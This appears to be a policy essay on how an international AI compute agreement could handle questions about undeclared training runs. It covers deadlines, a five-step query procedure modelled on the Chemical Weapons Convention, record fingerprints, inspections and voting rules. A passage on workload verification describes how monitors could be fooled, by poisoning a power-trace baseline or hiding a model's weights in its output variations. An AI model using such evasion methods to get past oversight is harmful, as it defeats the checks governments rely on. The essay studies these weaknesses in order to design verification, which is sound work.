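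Gan finds a similar problem on a longer timescale. In the model, both countries stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the country that is behind began cheating at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. It would need 8.61 months if it began a year later, and only 5.74 if it began after two years. If the agreement required governments to detect cheating within a year, inspectors could take ten months to catch a country that began cheating at month 12 and still meet the standard, but that country would already be ahead.

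Gan's figures also suggest that deadlines need not shrink as fast as compute grows. Over those two years compute grows 16-fold, while the catch-up time only about halves, partly because Gan assumes that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. If governments mainly fear being overtaken, and care less about the exact limit on a training run, a deadline of a few hours would be shorter than necessary. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, not as estimates of what any country could do.

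The length of the whole procedure still matters in Gan's model. In the main example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both countries until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. The steps proposed below could take 17 days. Interpolating between Gan's figures suggests that the agreement would stop being worthwhile about two months sooner if a government had to complete all the steps before responding to cheating.

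The limit will probably fall as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise compute thresholds regularly, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. An agreement could therefore state the formula instead of a number of days, and require each site's deadline to be recalculated whenever its register of chips changes. The deadline would also need a minimum of perhaps 24 hours, since officials can check very little in four hours. If the formula gave a shorter deadline, only continuous monitoring or slower chips could keep the risk within the agreed amount.

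### Time limits in published proposals

Scher and colleagues set the clearest deadlines. Their draft treaty gives a questioned state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to provide clarification. They halved Article IX's ten days because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even five may be too long.

By the formula above, five days is far too long for some sites and needlessly short for others. Sudria's site could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, or 17 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. Sixteen of the same accelerators, about the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered, would use only 0.3% of the limit in the same time. The draft also requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve any large run before it starts, so it does not rely on the deadline alone. It discusses varying another deadline, the one for coming under the treaty, by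 size. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100s might have ten days, and those with more than 10,000 another 30.

Other proposals are less specific about time limits. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification to a precautionary shutdown, but do not say how long each should take. Wasil and colleagues want to detect violations before a state gains a meaningful advantage, but leave the handling of violations to future work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers the technology for verifying and enforcing an agreement, but not the institutions that would resolve disputes.

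### Five steps

The deadlines in this table suit a site of Sudria's size and a serious anomaly.

| Step | Trigger | Clock | Required answer | Next step if the doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical query | The secretariat finds a total outside the agreed range | 3 days | Job logs, power readings and a specific cause | Any state may send a request |
| Bilateral request | A state doubts that answer or has its own evidence | 3 days | Records that settle the doubt, and an explanation of how they do so | Council request |
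| Council request | The bilateral answer is late or inadequate | 3 days | The same, addressed to the council | Expert review |
| Expert review | The asking state rejects the answer | 7 days | Full logs, interviews with engineers, repeats of sample jobs | Inspection |
| Inspection | The experts cannot reconcile the figures | Access within 24 hours | Entry to the site and its records | The council considers whether the state broke the agreement |

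The technical query follows the method used in Syria, in which the secretariat's experts raise a mismatch directly with the state's experts. For compute, the secretariat's experts would work under written terms of reference and a deadline, which the team in Syria did not have.

It makes sense to start with a technical query because most anomalies may be faults. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a mismatch does not show whether cheating, a hardware error or faulty software caused it. An agreement that treated every bug as a violation would soon collapse because of false alarms. But if a cheating state can blame any mismatch on a malfunction, detection deters less. The secretariat could count how often each state blames a malfunction, because that explanation is much less convincing the third month in a row.

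The next three steps mostly copy Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the experts' factual report and the duty to explain how the information resolves the doubt. The sequence also fills some of the article's gaps by setting a deadline for every round, whereas Article IX sets one only for the first answer, and by starting the expert review without a vote.

The agreement should also specify how to treat a state that does not respond. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate could count as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume it indicates a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The first rule is easy to defend, but the second is riskier because a state might refuse in order to protect lawful military work.

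Governments could do part of the inspection step today. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors with access could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as ready for use, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The same paper cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and monitoring for active deception. The scheme's designers judged that level not yet feasible. An early inspection could count the chips, but might not catch a state actively deceiving the inspectors.

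### One deadline or several?

Different anomalies should have different deadlines, even though a single deadline would be simpler, because three days is far too short for a misplaced form about a small cluster. US rules already give chemical companies different deadlines for different requests. The Commerce Department's BIS allows 30 working days for ordinary information requests but only five for a request under Article IX.

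A compute agreement could set the deadline by the size of the unexplained gap. A state might have 30 days if the gap is below 1% of the limit, ten days if it is between 1% and 10%, and the time given by the formula if it is larger. Sudria's gap is at least 18% of the limit even if the site ran at only 30% utilisation, so it would get the shortest deadline. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain and Russia each decided how urgent their own questions were. A numerical rule would avoid arguments about urgency, provided states had agreed on normal utilisation beforehand.

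A state could disguise a banned run as many small gaps at different sites. The secretariat should therefore add up each state's unexplained operations across all its sites over a year and use the total to set the deadline.

### Keeping the records

Once an operator receives the first query, it should have to stop deleting job logs, power readings and intermediate copies of models. But a query about April would arrive only in May, so operators would also have to keep these records for a minimum period before any query. Sixty days would cover the month itself, the time needed to file the declaration and the secretariat's comparison.

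Privacy is a stronger objection to this than cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data customers send to a model adds around 0.01% to the cost of processing it. But the data may include medical records or classified intelligence, so they suggest keeping it for perhaps only days if no discrepancy has appeared. That would be too short for an agreement with monthly declarations. A sensible compromise would be to keep only a sample of the sensitive data for the full 60 days, along with the job logs and power readings, which reveal little about customers.

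The operator should not choose the sample. Baker and colleagues describe one method in which the operator sends the verifier a hash of each record, a short digital fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the contents. The verifier then picks at random which records the operator must keep. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes checking random samples of records that the operator has committed to in advance.

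Fingerprints would also help in a dispute. If Sudria filed one for each day's job log, any log it later rewrote would no longer match its fingerprint. Sudria could still destroy a log, but the fingerprint would show that the log had existed.

### Pausing or slowing the disputed work

The five steps take 17 days if Sudria uses all the time allowed. At full speed, the site could perform 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. It would use up the tenth that governments had agreed to risk before the second step even began. Shorter deadlines cannot solve this, because experts need time to repeat jobs and read logs. The agreement therefore has to limit the disputed work while the later steps continue.

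Baker and colleagues treat a shutdown as an emergency measure for extreme cases because of its high economic cost. At the $2 an hour they assume for renting an H100, stopping Sudria's whole site would cost $4.8 million a day. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy, so a pause would mostly just delay the developer. It would do much more harm to a hospital or bank that depends on a model running at the site.

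Slowing the site is a milder option. At a quarter of its normal speed, Sudria's site would take 11.6 days to perform the 10²⁵ operations that governments were willing to risk. The agreement could therefore let Sudria either answer within three days while the site runs at full speed, or answer within 11 days while it runs at quarter speed. This would give a state more time if it needed it, without helping it finish a hidden run.

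The draft by Scher and colleagues contains several similar powers. Its technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, and operators would have to switch off chips whose use the body could not verify well enough. The body could also limit the speed of connections between chips, so that they could run finished models but not do a large training run. If that worked reliably, it would be the best interim measure, because customers would barely notice. The draft does not link any of these measures to an unanswered question.

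### Can a company answer in three days?

Governments would object that the records belong to private companies. American chemical companies get five working days, which is longer than the whole period proposed here. Hurried answers are also likely to contain mistakes, which the other side may take for lies.

The objection is weaker for compute than for chemicals. To declare a monthly total, an operator must already have added it up from its job logs, so the secretariat would mostly be asking for existing files. If states agreed in advance on a standard set of files, companies could practise producing it. Under BIS's *Part 717*, an American company has four hours to consent to a challenge inspection, and if it doesn't, the government seeks a warrant. Giving consent is much simpler than explaining accounts, but the rule shows that a government can require a private company to respond very quickly.

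The objection remains serious for companies that rent out their chips, because they may know which customer used an accelerator but not what the customer ran on it, and the customer may be abroad. The slower option would suit these cases. States should also be able to mark a three-day answer as provisional and correct it within ten days without penalty, as long as they have preserved the logs. Without that protection, company lawyers would probably make the first answer as vague as possible.

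### The right to skip steps

If Norland learned that a banned run had already reached 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the site could complete the rest in less than six days. A 17-day procedure would end too late, so any state should be able to request an inspection immediately, as under Article IX. The secretariat could ask Sudria for an explanation while the inspectors travelled, as under the test-ban treaty, so that Sudria would get a hearing without delaying the inspection.

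Scher and colleagues also allow requests for inspections based on credible information, but their council must approve each one by consensus. The host then has 24 hours to grant access, during which officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would catch somebody carrying chips out, but Sudria could still delete a model or send it abroad over the network. The inspectors would also need to monitor the site's network connection from the moment of the request.

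### If Sudria has miscounted

Suppose Sudria's figure of 6 × 10²⁵ operations is for April, and the secretariat sends its query on 5 May. The operator confirms the same day that it has stopped deleting records. On 8 May it sends its job logs and power readings, which show that the site was busy all month. The operator explains that it left out calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. With those included, the total is 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

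The secretariat repeats a few sample jobs and finds that the chips perform about a third more operations than the operator had counted. The corrected total implies 31% utilisation, which is within the agreed range. Sudria amends its declaration, and the secretariat closes the issue on 10 May without any government accusing another.

The correction could still reveal an earlier violation. If Sudria had used the same method to count an earlier training run and declared it at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the true figure would be about 1.07 × 10²⁶, slightly over the limit. Sudria would have broken the agreement without meaning to, so the agreement would need rules for handling such mistakes.

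### If Sudria is hiding a run

Suppose the missing operations went into a secret training run. On 8 May Sudria replies that 42,000 accelerators were out of use throughout April, but sends no repair records. Switching that many off should have cut the site's power demand by almost 30 megawatts, and the meters show no such drop.

The secretariat can turn this answer into an interim measure by requiring Sudria to keep the 42,000 accelerators switched off, with a meter on each row to confirm it. Sudria loses nothing if the accelerators are broken, and the measure stops any part of a training run that is using them.

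Norland sends a bilateral request the same day, asking for the repair records and the serial numbers of the idle chips. On 11 May Sudria replies that maintenance is a commercial matter. Norland goes to the council, receives the same answer on 14 May, and rejects it. By 21 May the experts have found that the job logs for 11 days in April do not match the fingerprints Sudria filed at the time. Inspectors enter the next day and find that nearly all the accelerators work.

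The inspectors still cannot prove what the chips were used to train, but they have shown that Sudria gave a false explanation and altered its records. The agreement could make each of these acts a violation in its own right, whereas the OPCW's team in Syria had no such rules to apply.

The interim measure would keep the hidden run below the limit until the inspectors arrived. The run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations when the query arrived. If Sudria had then moved the whole site to the run, the run would have passed the limit on 19 May, three days before the inspectors entered. With 42,000 chips switched off from 8 May, it would have reached only about 8.8 × 10²⁵ by the time they entered.

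More frequent declarations would help even more. The hidden run used half the limit before anyone asked a question, mostly because Sudria declared its operations only once a month. With weekly declarations and the same four days for the secretariat to compare the figures, the query would have arrived after the run had used only 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

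## How could such a procedure withstand misuse, secrecy and deadlock?

A compute agreement could limit misuse by requiring every question to name a discrepancy. It could protect secrets by having sealed equipment check the records, and avoid deadlock by letting inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects. Each remedy has a drawback, and the sealed equipment is not ready. The rules below are illustrations unless they come from a treaty or a named proposal.

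### Too many questions

In the dispute over Ukrainian laboratories, some of the documents Russia sent with its questions were too blurred to read. The United States asked for better copies, but Russia called the formal meeting instead. Chalmers and Wingo warn that large amounts of material can overwhelm governments with few experts, and that these governments may then accept forgeries or doubt genuine documents. A state can also ask for something no government would hand over, such as military secrets, and then call the refusal evasive.

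A compute agreement could require each request to name the site, the month, the declared figure and the evidence against that figure. A secretariat official would check within a day that the request included all four, without judging how good the evidence was. This check would have stopped Russia's counter-request of 2023, which asked Germany what it knew about incidents that Ukraine had reported. Chalmers and Wingo found that the counter-request expressed no clear doubt about Germany's own compliance.

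The filter would also block some honest doubts. Suppose an engineer tells Norland that Sudria is hiding a training run at its site, but doesn't know when it started. Norland cannot name a discrepancy, and quoting the engineer could expose him. The agreement should let Norland pass the tip to the secretariat in confidence. The secretariat could compare it with the power readings and chip records it already holds, and send its own query if it found a discrepancy. Norland would give up its right to an answer within three days by taking this route. This would not help with a hidden site, because the secretariat would have no data on it.

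Chalmers and Wingo are wary of such filters. They think limits on evidence would curb abuse but also rule out new ways of resolving a doubt, and they would rather have states discuss what they expect from consultation. That advice suits the test-ban treaty, under which questions should be rare. A compute agreement would produce figures for every large site every month, so a standard form would be much more useful there.

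Limiting how many requests one state can have open with another, for example to three, could also help. Ten allies could still have 30 open between them, so the secretariat should merge requests about the same discrepancy. The limit would also favour a state that cheats a little at a dozen sites. Requests supported by the secretariat's own measurements should therefore not count towards the limit.

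The agreement could also require a state to answer a request before its own counter-request is considered. That would have changed little in 2021, because Russia sent its answers and its own questions in the same note. It would work better against a state that replies only with questions. But it could also encourage states to ask first. If Sudria expected a question from Norland, it could send a trivial one and insist that Norland answer first. The rule should therefore apply only to questions about the same discrepancy, and a well-evidenced question about another site should have its own deadline.

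### Answering without giving away secrets

An honest explanation may reveal sensitive information. Job logs show which customers used a site and how heavily, training code contains the design of a model, and some of the work may be military. A government that has complied with the agreement might therefore withhold the explanation, even if that makes it look guilty.

Managed access would let inspectors count accelerators, read serial numbers and check power meters while the operator covered screens and replaced customers' names with codes. The inspectors would then choose some jobs for a sealed computer to repeat. For training, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method where the developer regularly saves snapshots of the model, and a checker reruns the work between two snapshots to see whether the results match.

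The sealed computer could report only "yes" or "no", which would reveal almost nothing about the model. If doubt remained, the host could let it report more. Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes might already leak an algorithm, whereas a large model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could fill terabytes. They suggest that the host's own employees could look at the records next. Foreign inspectors would read the code only as a last resort, because doing so would end its confidentiality.

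Military sites need a different rule. Under the test-ban treaty, a host can restrict access to areas of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. A compute agreement could let each state keep a limited number of accelerators closed to inspectors. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 accelerators like Sudria's would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the illustrative limit for a training run. The cap would have to cover all of a state's closed sites together and fall as chips became faster.

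### Can anyone check a workload without seeing it?

On a small scale, researchers can detect hidden AI training without access to any code or data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one accelerator and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A monitor then looked for departures from that pattern. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

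The test used a very small model, and the method may be hard to scale. At the same error rate, monitors on 100,000 accelerators would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

An operator could also sabotage the reference recording. Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of the data that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed training that ran alongside permitted work, and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control what the chip ran while they made the recording.

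Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would extend the fingerprinting of job logs to all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would have to send randomly chosen data to a sealed facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding a misreported record.

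The operator could still hide messages in the small random variations in a model's answers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, the operator of a site with 200,000 accelerators could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. They have not yet built the device, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that each side can check a signed report on the software inside before releasing any data. But both sides must trust that the software will not copy the data out. They must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and rival governments may well not. The fingerprinting device avoids the need to trust the manufacturer because each side could watch the other's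 equipment through optical splitters.

None of these methods was ready for a treaty in December 2026. The engineering firm Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for repeating computations on a single rack of accelerators, and a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing where a government-funded team attacks the checks and publishes the results, including failures. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David disclaims expertise, but the state of the pilots supports this judgement.

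A limit on the size of training runs may be harder to check than a complete pause. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes that checking whether training follows the rules is arguably more demanding than checking that a site only runs finished models. The imagined agreement between Norland and Sudria allows training up to a limit, so its inspectors would face the harder task. For now, they would have to rely mostly on managed access, and some doubts would remain because the host would not reveal enough to settle them.

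### Who can stop an inspection?

The states with the most compute are likely to attract the most suspicion, and they would have allies on any council. The voting rule determines how many allies they need to block action against them.

| Rule | Vote | What the accused state needs to stop an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 members must vote to block | 31 votes |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 members must vote to approve | 22 members who do not vote yes |
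| Draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues | The council must approve by consensus | One objection |

An approval rule protects companies from harassment, but it may prevent inspections altogether. Chalmers and Wingo cite the US National Academy of Sciences, which conceded in a report that the test-ban council might demand so much evidence that it never approved an inspection. Under a blocking rule, one worried government can send inspectors even if most of the council would rather not decide. That removes the deadlock in the council, but governments are still reluctant to act, and none has requested a challenge inspection since 1997.

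A compute agreement could combine the two approaches. If experts had examined the records and failed to reconcile the figures, only a three-quarters majority of the council could stop an inspection. If a state skipped the earlier steps and relied on its own intelligence, a simple majority could stop it. The accused state would have more protection where the evidence was weaker. But a cheating state with many allies could block the most urgent inspections.

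Voting would be pointless in an agreement between two powers. If both had to approve an inspection, the suspect could veto it, and if the suspect had no vote, the accuser would decide alone. The two could instead allow each other a fixed number of inspections a year, with no approval needed. This would limit harassment, although one side might wait to cheat until the other had used up its quota.

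### Should silence count against a state?

A state that misses the deadline for answering should face immediate consequences, but its silence should not automatically count as proof of a violation. The secretariat could record the missed deadline without a vote, since this only requires checking dates. Any limit on the disputed work would then stay in place until the state answered in full. The limit would remain even if the council were divided, so the state would gain nothing from deadlock.

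The council should decide whether a state's silence points to a banned training run. Silence can have innocent causes, such as lost logs or military secrecy, so the council could reach that conclusion only if the state had also refused a confidential check, such as one that reports only "yes" or "no". There would be far fewer innocent explanations for refusing such a check, though the state might sincerely distrust the equipment.

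A late answer deserves milder treatment. If Sudria sent complete logs two days late, the secretariat should note the delay and close the matter. Repeated delays could lead to more frequent checks. For evidence that remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, so that a state cannot commit a serious violation through many small, doubtful ones. But this would sometimes penalize an honest state with poor records for a violation it had not committed.

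### Does a neutral finding bring more states along?

Forty-five states joined the 2021 request about Navalny, but only seven joined the 2023 request about tear gas in Ukraine. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that the OPCW's findings may explain the wide support in 2021. Its laboratories had confirmed that a nerve agent poisoned Navalny. In 2023, the Secretariat had reached no conclusion about the tear gas. Their explanation is plausible because a government with no laboratory of its own could rely on the OPCW's results without having to trust British or German ones.

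There are other explanations, though. The seven states of 2023 were the members of the Group of Seven, so they may have acted as a group without seeking more signatures. They also asked bluntly about Russia's conduct in a war, and some governments may not have wanted to take sides. The 2021 questions were harder to call hostile because they were milder and were sent under a procedure that Russia itself had recommended after Salisbury.

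The 2026 request about Navalny's death is also inconclusive. It relied on national laboratories and came from only five states, as the theory would predict. But 38 states backed the European Union's statement on the case, so the number of signatures on a request may depend mostly on how many the organisers want. FDD had urged the five to have OPCW experts verify their claims, which would have given other governments a neutral result to rely on.

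A neutral finding probably helps, but these cases cannot show how much. In a compute agreement, the secretariat could publish its chip counts and power estimates before any government made an accusation. The agreement should not require such a finding before a state can ask questions, because a state could then block every question by keeping the secretariat out.

### Is Article IX the wrong model?

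A critic could argue that the comparison fails because the most serious questions about compute would be between two rivals, the United States and China, where a few companies hold much of the world's most advanced compute. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, so when one doubts another, there are usually many uninvolved members to judge the answer. Questions between the two rivals would be much more like the accusations over Salisbury and Navalny, which letters did not settle, than like Britain's private queries about old stockpiles.

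AI technology also changes much faster than nerve agents do, so a list of chips and training methods could be out of date within two years. No AI body resembles the OPCW, whose staff can resolve many problems before any government complains.

The lack of an organisation is the easiest of these objections to answer, because the OPCW did not exist when states signed the Convention in 1993 either. Some of the groundwork could begin without a treaty. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed verification that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends audited company reports on compute as a first step.

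Dean and Larsen, who propose the same kind of report, consider its basic form too weak to verify a slowdown. It would therefore not satisfy a rival government, but it would give companies practice in explaining discrepancies. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to carry out research on verification that both countries could trust.

Rapid change is a reason to write rules as formulas, like the deadlines that depend on a site's capacity, and to revise them often. This answer is only partly convincing, because two rivals would have to agree on each revision.

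Concentration helps because inspectors would have fewer sites to visit and fewer companies to train. An agreement between two powers would not need a council of 41 states. Baker and colleagues point to arms-control studies that recommend a permanent consultative commission, in which experts deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. The United States and China could set one up with Article IX's fixed deadline and duty to explain.

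The rivalry between the two powers is a harder problem. An exchange of letters would not stop either one from abandoning the limits. But even if both wanted the limits to last, they would still face miscounted operations, broken chips and late reports, and each would need a way to ask about them without accusing the other of cheating.
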